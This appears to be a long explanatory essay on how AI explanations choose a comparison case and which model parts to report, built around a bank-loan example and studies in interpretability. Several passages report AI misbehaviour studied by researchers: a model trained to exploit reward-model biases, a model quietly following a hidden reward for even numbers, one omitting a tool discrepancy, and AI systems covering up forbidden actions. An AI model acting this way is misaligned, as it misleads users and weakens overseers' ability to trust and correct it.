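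The last group's answers, given in hindsight, best predicted which foils people chose, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. The three measures overlap a good deal, but hindsight was also the best predictor when the researchers analysed them together. Besch and Gerstenberg think the outcome itself gives people information. Once readers know that Sally opened the window, they can infer that she was hot or wanted to help someone who was, and this changes which alternatives seem likely.

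The person replying to the loan applicant should therefore start from the refusal and consider what this applicant would think could have happened instead. An earlier approval by the same bank is an obvious candidate. The most similar application in the bank's files is a poor candidate because the applicant has never seen it.

The second experiment gave the same scenes to four language models, 50 times each. The table shows how often a model's most common choice of foil matched the most common human choice.

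| Model | Matches in 15 scenes |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 |

With three options per scene, random guessing would match about five times. Newer models have overtaken all four, and the researchers allowed only one-letter answers with no written reasoning, so a current chatbot may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may have to state the alternative they have in mind.

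The experiments used few scenes and a fixed list of foils, and every question was about a person's action rather than an AI's decision. Written questions also lack the stress that often reveals the foil in speech. "Why did you refuse *me*?" suggests a comparison with other people, while "Why did you refuse me *now*?" suggests a comparison with last year.

### Using the answer the user would have given

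If users do a task themselves, the system can predict the answer they would probably have given and use that as the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 628 people who had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters.

One character, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates. The ordinary explanation listed all the advantages of pilates, including that it is low-intensity and that people can do it indoors. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

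To produce such explanations, the researchers built one model from an expert's choices and another from 100 choices by 20 lay people. The second model supplied the foil, the wrong answer a typical person was most likely to give. The system then compared the two exercises on each criterion, and a language model turned the differences into sentences.

Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. On the last five, after adjustment for how well they had started, those who had seen contrastive explanations with a predicted foil got 47% right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had no AI at any stage. The contrastive explanations improved skill without a statistically significant loss of accuracy during the 14 tasks, which was 56%, compared with 58% for the ordinary ones.

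It is less clear how much the foil's quality mattered. The group given random exercises as foils got 41% right at the end, and its difference from the group given predicted foils was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was a fairly reasonable choice in this task. They also used one model of lay choices for everyone, although people's choices varied widely, and they expect a model fitted to each person to do better.

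The contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. The AI was wrong in four of the 14 tasks, and participants followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. In those four tasks, the foil was even worse than the AI's suggestion. A comparison with a weak alternative can make a wrong answer look good, so a bank should not choose a foil just because it makes the refusal easy to defend.

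The researchers measured how well people learned to choose exercises, not how well they understood the AI. They simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. The AI's explanations were also partly justifications, since they gave reasons for thinking pilates suited Natalie better. The study is therefore weak evidence that such explanations would help a loan applicant understand a refusal. The researchers tested skill straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether the gain lasts.

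### When the explainer picks the wrong foil

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied software agents that choose actions using stored beliefs, goals and preferences. Such an agent can identify which of its reasons explain why it took one action rather than a given alternative. In one example, an agent with the goal of getting coffee fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, but only two are needed to explain why it did not get a colleague's card instead. The agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that.

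A short explanation is less useful if it answers a question the user didn't have. Winikoff showed people a robot that flips a pancake with a spatula once the first side is ready. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", which explains why the robot did not toss the pancake in the air. Participants preferred the full explanation, which also mentioned that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that tossing the pancake may not have occurred to them. They may have wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment.

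Across six scenarios, the 104 participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two, preferred the full one in two, and had no clear preference in the other two. Those who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more, but this does not show that they understood the systems better. In two scenarios, people who received the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. An explainer who is unsure which alternative the user has in mind therefore cannot assume that giving every reason is harmless.

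A foil can also influence what people do next. Participants in the exercise study who rejected the AI's suggestion were more likely to choose a particular exercise if the explanation had named it as the alternative, even when the foil was random. If a bank compares the applicant with somebody who has no debt, the applicant may think the bank expects borrowers to have none.

### Several foils, or none

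Winikoff handles unstated foils by having the agent list every alternative it could have chosen and leave out a reason only if it is irrelevant to all of them. If the loan applicant might be thinking of the colleague or of last year, the explanation includes the missed payment and the debt but omits income. If the applicant might also be thinking of the friend who earns €45,000, the explanation has to include income too, so it covers the whole formula. The method is therefore most useful when there are few plausible foils.

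A combined list also does not show which question each reason answers. The bank could write: "Your debt is €10,000 higher than when we approved your application last year. We approve applicants with your income and debt if they have missed no payments." Each sentence states its comparison, so the applicant can ignore the one that does not answer their question.

Some users have no foil. They may have had no expectations, or not know what else the system could have done, but the bank still has to reply to them. Philosophers disagree about whether a question without a foil can be answered with an explanation. Contrastivists hold that all explanation is contrastive. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) tries to reconcile this view with the apparently opposite one.

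If a decision has only two possible outcomes, the reply can give the considerations on both sides. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CLoVE. It explains the decisions of language models that judge text, for example by labelling a user's request harmful or harmless. Every explanation has the form "because ... despite ...".

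In one example, somebody asks how to cut the heads off fish they are cooking, and the judge wrongly labels the request harmful. CLoVE's explanation is that the judge did so because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". A user who expected the other label can see the considerations for that label in the explanation. Somebody responsible for the judge can see that its definition of harm is too broad.

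CLoVE produces an explanation in three steps:

- A separate language model argues for each possible label and condenses its arguments into short concepts.
- An attribution method called LIME picks out the words in the request that most supported each label. For the fish, these were "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
- Another language model checks each concept against those words and removes any that they do not support.

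This check does not establish that the concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", as Gajcin and colleagues describe them, because the procedure never changes a concept and runs the judge again. A language model might accept "distressing imagery" because it fits the words "cut off", even if the judge reacted to those words for another reason. The check can remove concepts that have no basis in the influential words, but those that remain may still be unfaithful.

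There is also little evidence from users. Gajcin and colleagues combined many of these explanations into general rules and tested them with 18 people from their own organisation, who predicted the judge's decisions on ten requests. Participants given these rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those given rules from an older method.

The format suits the loan well. The bank could write, "We refused your application because of a missed payment and €20,000 of debt, despite your income of €40,000." It can take these reasons straight from the formula, so it does not need a language model to guess them. The applicant learns that income counted in their favour, which a ranked list of attributions might not make clear. The sentence does not show what changed since last year, so it works best as an opening reply that invites questions.

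### When to ask the user

The bank should ask which comparison the applicant has in mind if the likely ones lead to different answers and the applicant's wording doesn't show which is meant. An applicant who asks "Why did you turn me down when you lent to me last year?" has already named the comparison. The bank also doesn't need to ask when every plausible comparison leads to the same reason. For example, if the applicant had already owed €20,000 when the bank approved last year's application, and had missed the payment only afterwards, comparisons with that application and with the colleague's case would both point to the missed payment.

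Asking users which alternative they have in mind can have drawbacks. In the exercise study, one group gave their own answer before the AI explained why its suggestion was better. This made the foil exactly right whenever they disagreed with the AI, but they did not learn significantly more than people who saw a predicted foil. They also felt less competent and less free to choose. However, they had to commit to an answer in all 14 tasks, and the AI criticised every answer that differed from its own. The result is therefore a reason not to question a loan officer before every application, but it is only weak evidence against asking a refused applicant once what they had expected.

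Winikoff also recommends letting users state the foil. Few people would know how to answer if the bank asked for a "foil", so it is better to ask, "Are you comparing this with another application, either your own or someone else's?" If the applicant mentions the colleague, the bank normally cannot disclose that person's details, but it can calculate a score from figures the applicant supplies. It should make clear that the answer depends on those figures. If the colleague in fact owes nothing, the applicant's debt is also part of the answer.

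A bank that sends a standard refusal letter cannot ask the applicant anything before giving its reasons. If the applicant has applied before, the bank can use the letter to compare the two applications, because it has both sets of figures and the applicant probably remembers the earlier result. It can then include a contact for any other comparison the applicant wants.

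## Selecting parts of the model to report, and whether that is enough

Once the bank knows which comparison the applicant has in mind, it has to choose what to report. A formula with three terms leaves little to choose, but a neural network has too many parts to list, so anyone who explains its output has to pick some of them. Some tools built to help with this score the inputs, others trace the steps inside the model, and a method from 2026 turns the model's internal activity into sentences.

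### Scoring the inputs

An attribution measures a contribution relative to a starting point, which researchers call the baseline. For the loan, the baseline for the attributions of +8 for income, −3 for the missed payment and −2 for debt is a person with no income, no missed payments and no debt.

Now suppose the bank's average applicant earns €30,000, has missed no payments and owes €10,000, which gives a score of 6 − 0 − 1 = 5. Compared with this person, the applicant gains 2 points for income, loses 3 for the missed payment and loses 1 for debt. The missed payment now has the largest attribution instead of income, although neither the formula nor the applicant has changed. Other baselines change the list again:

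| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Missed payment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No income, missed payments or debt | 0 | +8 | −3 | −2 |
| The average applicant | 5 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| The applicant's own application last year | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Someone with the same income and missed payment but no debt | 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Each row is correct and adds up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline's. The rows differ because each baseline is a different foil, the case the applicant is compared with. A baseline of zero explains why the applicant scored 3 rather than 0, but it doesn't explain the refusal well, because the bank would also refuse someone who scored 0. The average applicant is a better baseline because the bank would approve that person, but the applicant may have a different comparison in mind.

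Anyone who runs attribution software on its default settings accepts a baseline, perhaps without noticing. The choice of baseline also lets the bank mislead. To draw attention away from how it treats missed payments, it could use the last row and still print only true numbers. A list of attributions should therefore name its baseline in plain words, such as "compared with our average applicant".

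Some methods can give different explanations even when the baseline stays the same. LIME, which the CLoVE method uses to find influential words, makes many randomly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The philosopher Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that repeating the sampling can produce different results. This would hardly matter for the loan formula, where a missed payment always subtracts 3 points. But inputs interact in a neural network, so another batch of copies can change how much influence LIME assigns to each input.

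### Tracing the steps inside a language model

Input attributions do not show what happens between the input and the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to show this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

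The model's neurons do not reveal which, because most of them respond to several things that seem unrelated. The researchers therefore worked in stages:

1. They trained a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses 30 million features in place of its neurons. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing. The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers added "error nodes" to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes.
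2. For the Dallas prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the answer.
3. They pruned the graph by removing features and connections that contributed little to the answer.
4. They labelled the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped related ones by hand into "supernodes" such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

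In the finished diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its account on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used a representation of the state to choose the city.

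Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those they captured only a small fraction of what the model did. The graph also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which move information between words.

### Putting internal activity into words

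Reading an attribution graph takes practice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose output anyone can read. It starts with the activations at one point in a text and one layer of the model, which form a long list of numbers. A language model called the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs about this list. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from the paragraphs alone.

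The researchers train both models to make the reconstruction error small. If h is the original list and ĥ is the reconstructed one, then

Error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To calculate this, they subtract the lists number by number, square the differences and add them up, then average over many activations. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

Fraction of variance explained = 1 − error ÷ (error from always guessing the average activation)

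For example, if always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the fraction is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method relies on the idea that if a reader can rebuild an activation from a paragraph, the paragraph must carry information about it. But the formula doesn't reward paragraphs for being readable or true, so the two models could in principle end up using a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries by another Claude model, which had read snippets of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ended. Some early runs without this training produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. There was little sign of a code after the training, since paraphrasing the paragraphs, shuffling them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly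 worse.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It ended the next line with "rabbit", and the paragraphs for the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of that line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in those paragraphs, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. This steered the rhyme to the new animal about half the time, though some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

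The paragraphs also contain false details, or confabulations. For a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about a text's theme were right more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. More training did not reduce the rate of false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the paragraphs for themes and distrust single details.

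These errors were measurable because the original text was available for comparison. Statements about what the model was internally considering can't be checked that way, and those are the ones someone asking for an explanation would want.

### What mattered to the model and what the user asked

Even when such tools correctly pick out the parts that mattered, the user may not understand the decision. One reason is that a part can be essential to the computation but irrelevant to the user's question. Lindsey and colleagues call many of the connections they found "boring". When the model adds two numbers, many active features represent only that the prompt is about maths or that the answer should be a number. The model could not answer without them, but they do not explain why it gave one number rather than another.

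The size of a contribution can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such bias favored chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came from ordinary cooking features, such as ones for herbs, and the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly. But when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". A list ordered by size would have put the cooking features at the top, and shortening it might have cut the reason a user would most want to know.

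When the baseline is zero, income has the same role in the loan refusal as the herbs have in the other example. Selecting better in both cases means choosing a comparison, such as chocolate rather than vegetables, and then testing which parts change the answer from one to the other.

### More than one selection fits

A user who receives a list of causes will probably assume it is the only possible list, but there are often others. The bank could describe its formula by saying that a missed payment takes 3 points off the score, or equally by saying that it raises the pass mark from 4 to 7. Under the second description, the applicant has 8 − 2 = 6 points and still fails. Both descriptions give the same decision for every possible applicant, so no set of decisions could show which is right. But the applicant may hear the lost points as a penalty for something they did, and the higher pass mark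 as a separate rule for a group of people.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to one value. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that many questions about the inside of a neural network may not be identifiable in this sense, and that this helps explain why findings in the field are so often false or fail to generalise.

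Their title refers to a study from 2009 in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The scan covered so many small regions that some matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this. Meloux and colleagues report that attribution methods, tools that extract features, and even some causal tests can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

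They recommend treating every explanation as an estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against a rival hypothesis. One obvious test is to compare it with an explanation of an untrained copy of the network. If a lending model and its untrained copy both yield a convincing explanation about missed payments, that explanation is not evidence of what the lending model learned.

Having more than one explanation isn't always a problem, since one refusal can have several true explanations that suit different comparisons. It becomes a problem when two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if something changed, and nobody has checked which prediction is right. The two descriptions of the bank's formula avoid this problem because they always lead to the same predictions.

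### Who supplies the labels

The diagram for Dallas is easy to follow because its parts have names like "Texas". The model did not come with those names. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, use Anthropic's graphs as a case study to argue that researchers supply much of what makes such explanations understandable. People decide which features belong together, what to call them and where one concept ends and another begins. (Pafla and colleagues also give the share of prompts with interpretable graphs as about 35%, which is higher than the quarter in Anthropic's own paper.)

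The danger is an inscription error, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's term for imposing your own categories on a system and then reading them back as if you had discovered them there. In the loan example, the term with the weight of −3 counts missed payments. A bank employee who labels it "unreliability" adds a claim that the formula does not contain. That label is false for an applicant who missed payments because their employer paid wages late, even though the formula was calculated correctly.

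Labels for features inside a language model leave even more room for this. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to texts about law and government in Texas. "Texas" is a fair name for what it does in that prompt, but in another prompt the legal part of its meaning might matter more. In the natural language autoencoder, another model's summaries shaped how the verbalizer writes, and it still used their short paragraphs and topic headings after training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduced unknown biases.

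Pafla and colleagues are right that people supply the labels, but those labels can still be accurate. People also invented the names and borders on maps, and travellers can check whether a road leads where the map shows. Researchers can similarly test a label by changing the features it describes and measuring what happens. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they did this. Swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones produced "Sacramento", which there would have been no particular reason to expect if "Texas" had been a bad label.

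Another intervention makes it less likely that such changes simply push the model towards a word. Claude Opus 4.6 read an instruction that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked it for an odd one. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed the reward for even numbers to a penalty in the verbalizer's paragraphs, without naming any number to produce, and converted this edit into a change in the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

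An intervention is a real test only if its result is not guaranteed in advance. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the way they change features guarantees that certain effects inside the model will match the graph. They put most weight on changes in the model's answers, which the method does not guarantee. Even a successful test shows only that a label predicts well in the cases tried. A different label might have predicted just as well, and, as with the law feature, a label can be too broad in one prompt and too narrow in another.

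Researchers can also automate the labelling. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model read descriptions of the features and sorted them into supernodes. On questions about capitals, like the Dallas one, it produced a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts, and its groups scored as well on automated measures of interpretability as groups made by people. Automation saves labour and makes the result depend less on one researcher's judgement, but it does not fully answer Pafla and colleagues, because a language model learns its categories from human writing.

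Pafla and colleagues go further and argue that looking inside the model is the wrong approach for everyday users. They think understanding comes from being able to test, question and correct a system, which they illustrate with a clinic's scoring rule and a disrupted queue. Their argument would hold even if every label were perfect, because it is about what users need.

### Knowing the causes without understanding the decision

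A list can be relevant, well tested and properly labelled, and still leave out how its items lead to the answer. Páez borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student asked why the planet is warming can correctly answer "because of the increase of CO₂", but does not understand the warming without some grasp of the greenhouse effect that connects the two.

Páez argues that understanding shows in what people can do. Someone who understands a system can say what would have happened if things had been different, or how to bring about a different result. They may also be able to repair the system or take advantage of it. Researchers can therefore observe and test understanding.

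By this standard, "missed payment: −3" gives the applicant little information. They cannot tell whether a second missed payment would take off another 3 points, whether the deduction is smaller for high earners, or when it ends. The bank could add one sentence stating the rule missing from the list: "We take off 3 points for each payment missed in the last 24 months, whatever your income." The applicant missed the payment 14 months ago, so they can now work out that it will stop counting in about ten months, and that their score will then be 6 if nothing else changes.

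Páez cites two experiments that support this. In one, people saw maps highlighting the parts of a picture that had influenced an image classifier, but the maps helped them very little in predicting the classifier's output for new pictures. In the other, people who received only counterfactual explanations were no better than people with no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the system's advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice, so in that experiment stating a rule did not guarantee understanding either.

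### Whether "explainable" is the right word

Páez also objects to calling opaque models explainable at all, as Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher do in a 2021 paper. They hold that complexity never makes something unexplainable. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from ten laws that together imply that law, and the longer version is still an explanation, though harder to read. Likewise, they think a full list of a network's weights, together with the input, explains its output.

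Páez replies that this thesis is either trivial or false, depending on what "explanation" means. If it means the causes of an output, known or unknown, the thesis is trivial, because every output has causes. If it means a true description that somebody could write down, Páez denies that one is always available.

Páez gives two main reasons. First, even someone who could see every weight would not know how to relate the weights to the original inputs, because each input passes through many layers that mix it with all the others. Second, nobody can verify which weights the model is using, because many different settings would predict equally well.

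The argument about verification is weak. Many settings might fit the bank's past data, but the bank's computer stores only one, and an employee with access can read it. Researchers at Anthropic both read their model's activations and changed them, replacing Texas with California. The argument does apply to the refused applicant, who has no such access.

Relating weights to inputs is difficult, and attribution graphs are meant to solve this problem. They worked for about a quarter of prompts, which suggests that Páez is too pessimistic about some answers. For the other three quarters, they did not supply the description that Páez thinks is missing.

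Páez would replace the word "explainable" with "understandable". In Páez's view, a model is understandable if people can use it successfully, and an aid to understanding does not have to be strictly true. Páez recommends surrogate models, simpler models that imitate the original, such as a short list of if-then rules. They only have to be "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

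How accurate an explanation needs to be depends on the case. Suppose the bank summarised its formula as "We refuse anyone who has missed a payment and earns less than €50,000." This rule correctly predicts the applicant's refusal and the approvals of the colleague and the friend who had missed no payments. But it would also have refused the applicant last year, when the bank approved the loan. An applicant who remembers that approval will see that the rule is wrong, but a first-time applicant will not, and may give up on a loan they could get by paying off €10,000 of debt.

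### Whether a large model can be summarised

Surrogates raise the question of whether a very large model can be described both briefly and accurately. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to a model, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. Any useful summary must therefore get something wrong or leave something out.

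Pafla and colleagues add that a selective explanation may leave out what makes the model good. Early AI programmers had to write down their categories in advance, and the resulting systems broke easily. Neural networks avoided this by learning patterns from raw data and spreading them over a huge number of dimensions. Explaining such a network with a few named concepts brings back the kind of categories it succeeded without. Pafla and colleagues conclude that larger models perform better but are harder for users to understand.

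Some recent research is more encouraging. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the small part of a language model that best reproduces the whole model's output. They found that a small part, mostly in the early layers, is enough to reproduce the model's most likely next words.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, questions whether networks are as tangled as most researchers had assumed. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, and took this as evidence of superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata instead blames ordinary design problems and weak tools. With an improved design but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer become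 easy to interpret. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026), summarises further evidence from Goodfire. In one kind of language model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations made predictions only 2.9% worse by the usual measure of error. Most neurons had a single role that researchers could describe, and descriptions written by a program could predict when neurons would respond. The blogger points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether this holds for models with secret designs.

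If these findings hold up, they weaken the claim that networks are made of parts nobody can understand, but they provide less evidence that a person could understand a whole network. Even if a model had millions of clearly labelled neurons, nobody could keep them all in mind, so someone would still have to choose which ones to mention.

The compression argument is therefore strongest against promises to explain an entire model to a user. It is weaker against a short answer to one question about one decision, because that answer can leave out everything the two compared cases have in common. There are exceptions, including Zerilli's cases, in which many inputs contribute equally.

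### What selection is good for

Despite these objections, an explanation still has to select what to report. Every explanation, including the rules that Páez recommends, leaves things out, and the important parts have to be identified before anyone can explain how they fit together. A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how selection can lead to a good answer.

A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a programming tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. A user who saw the tool's output would ask why the model answered 491 and not 492. The verbalizer's paragraphs suggested that the model had calculated the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91, which were active as the model read the question, had outweighed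 features for the tool's 92.

The researchers could then have told the user: "The model had already worked out 491 and relied on that more than on the tool's result." This sentence names no features, needs no technical knowledge and answers the question the user would ask. A person had to write it, because neither tool identified which comparison mattered. It doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the mismatch. The paragraphs mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

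A rough selection can be useful to specialists even before anyone turns it into an explanation. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's paragraphs kept referring to the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote in that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The researchers could check the training data, so they did not need the paragraphs to be accurate in every detail, but a user who receives the same paragraphs usually has nothing to check them against.

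Research groups have increasingly chosen such practical uses over complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

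Part of the reason for the change is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, which fits the compression argument. But most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss misbehaviour. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. The change therefore does not show that a full explanation is impossible.

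Lindsey includes clear public communication about the causes of misbehaviour among the needs the team wants to meet. But the main users of the team's tools are investigators and the people who monitor models, who can compare several methods and discard a bad lead. A bank that uses these tools to answer its customers would have to do that checking itself, then choose the part of the results that answers the applicant's question.

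## Building the explanation on what the user already knows

An explanation can name the right cause and still fail if it relies on something the user does not know or accept. The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example in *Physics is fun to imagine* (1983), a BBC television interview. The interviewer had felt two magnets push each other apart and asked what was going on between them.

Farnam Street's *Richard Feynman on Why Questions* transcribes Feynman's answer, which starts with the example of Aunt Minnie, who is in hospital because she slipped on the ice and broke her hip. This explanation satisfies most people, but a visitor from another planet would not know why a broken hip leads to a hospital. Someone from Earth could also ask why ice is slippery, and then why water expands when it freezes. The questions stop only when the listener reaches something they are willing to accept.

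Feynman thought magnetic force could not be explained to people who know no physics in terms of anything familiar to them. He refused to say that magnets attract each other like rubber bands, telling his interviewer, "I would be cheating you". No rubber bands connect the magnets, so the comparison would soon mislead the listener. A curious listener would also ask why rubber bands pull back, and the answer involves electrical forces, which leads back to the original question.

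Feynman did use another familiar object, a chair. Nobody is surprised that a hand cannot pass through a chair, but electrical repulsion stops it. The same force is involved in magnets, where it acts over a longer distance. Rubber bands are just as familiar, but only the chair example involves the force being explained.

A bank could make the rubber-band mistake by comparing its formula to a shopkeeper who remembers late payers. The applicant would easily picture this, and might conclude that a good excuse would help and that a late payment will gradually count for less. But the formula doesn't take excuses into account, and it deducts the full 3 points until the 24 months are over.

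Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, apply Feynman's answer to AI. They complain that most methods describe a model's inner workings without regard for the reader. With attributions, for example, users have to work out from their own knowledge why an input mattered, and a lay person may not have that knowledge, as Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*.

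### Correcting the user's picture of the system

Suppose the applicant knows the bank's formula but thinks it counts only payments missed in the last 12 months. The applicant missed a payment 14 months ago, so they calculate 8 − 0 − 2 = 6 and expect approval. The bank only has to tell them that it counts the last 24 months, and they can then work out 8 − 3 − 2 = 3 themselves. It can leave out the weights and the pass mark, because the applicant already has those right.

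This approach is called model reconciliation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a set of corrections that brings the user's mental model closer to the system's. An explanation is complete if the system's decision follows from the user's corrected model, and the shortest complete explanation makes the fewest corrections needed for this.

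They developed the idea for robots that plan a series of actions. Such a robot picks the plan with the lowest cost according to its own model of what it can do. Its explanation is complete if

Cost of the robot's plan = cost of the cheapest plan

when a person works out both costs from their corrected mental model. The person can then see that no other plan would have been better. For the loan, the equivalent condition is that the applicant's corrected calculation leads to a refusal.

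In one example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. Fetch must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person who does not know about the risk of falling would see no point in tucking in the arm. To correct this, it is enough to tell them that Fetch can move only with its arm tucked in.

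The person still does not know that Fetch has to crouch. The plan makes sense without that fact, because Fetch crouches automatically when it tucks in its arm. But if they later steer Fetch themselves, they may try to raise its body while it moves. The smallest correction that explains one decision can therefore leave the user with mistaken beliefs that matter for the next one.

It can even stop explaining the original decision once the user learns more. For example, a second applicant might have the same figures but three false beliefs. This person thinks that the bank counts only 12 months of missed payments, that every €10,000 of debt takes off 2 points instead of 1, and that long-standing customers like them get an extra point.

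| What the second applicant has learned | Their calculation | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 − 0 − 4 + 1 = 5 | Approval |
| The bank counts 24 months | 8 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 2 | Refusal |
| Debt costs only 1 point per €10,000 | 8 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 4 | Approval |
| Long-standing customers get no extra point | 8 − 3 − 2 = 3 | Refusal |

The 24-month rule explains the refusal until the applicant reads how the bank treats debt, and then the refusal looks like a mistake again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further fact about the system can undo it. For this applicant, the shortest monotonic explanation is the 24-month rule together with the missing loyalty point. A bank that expects to deal with a customer for years has good reason to send both parts.

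### Tests with people

In a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method in a mock search for survivors in a damaged building. Rubble had blocked some paths and opened others, so the robot inside and its human commander outside had different maps.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot. Each explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's outdated map. The 12 people with no limit on length mostly marked every difference between the maps. The 10 told to use as little information as possible mostly marked the smallest set of differences that showed the route was best. So people do produce minimal corrections, but mainly when they have to be brief. The participants agreed more strongly that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes, such as comparisons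 between the route and others the commander might have expected.

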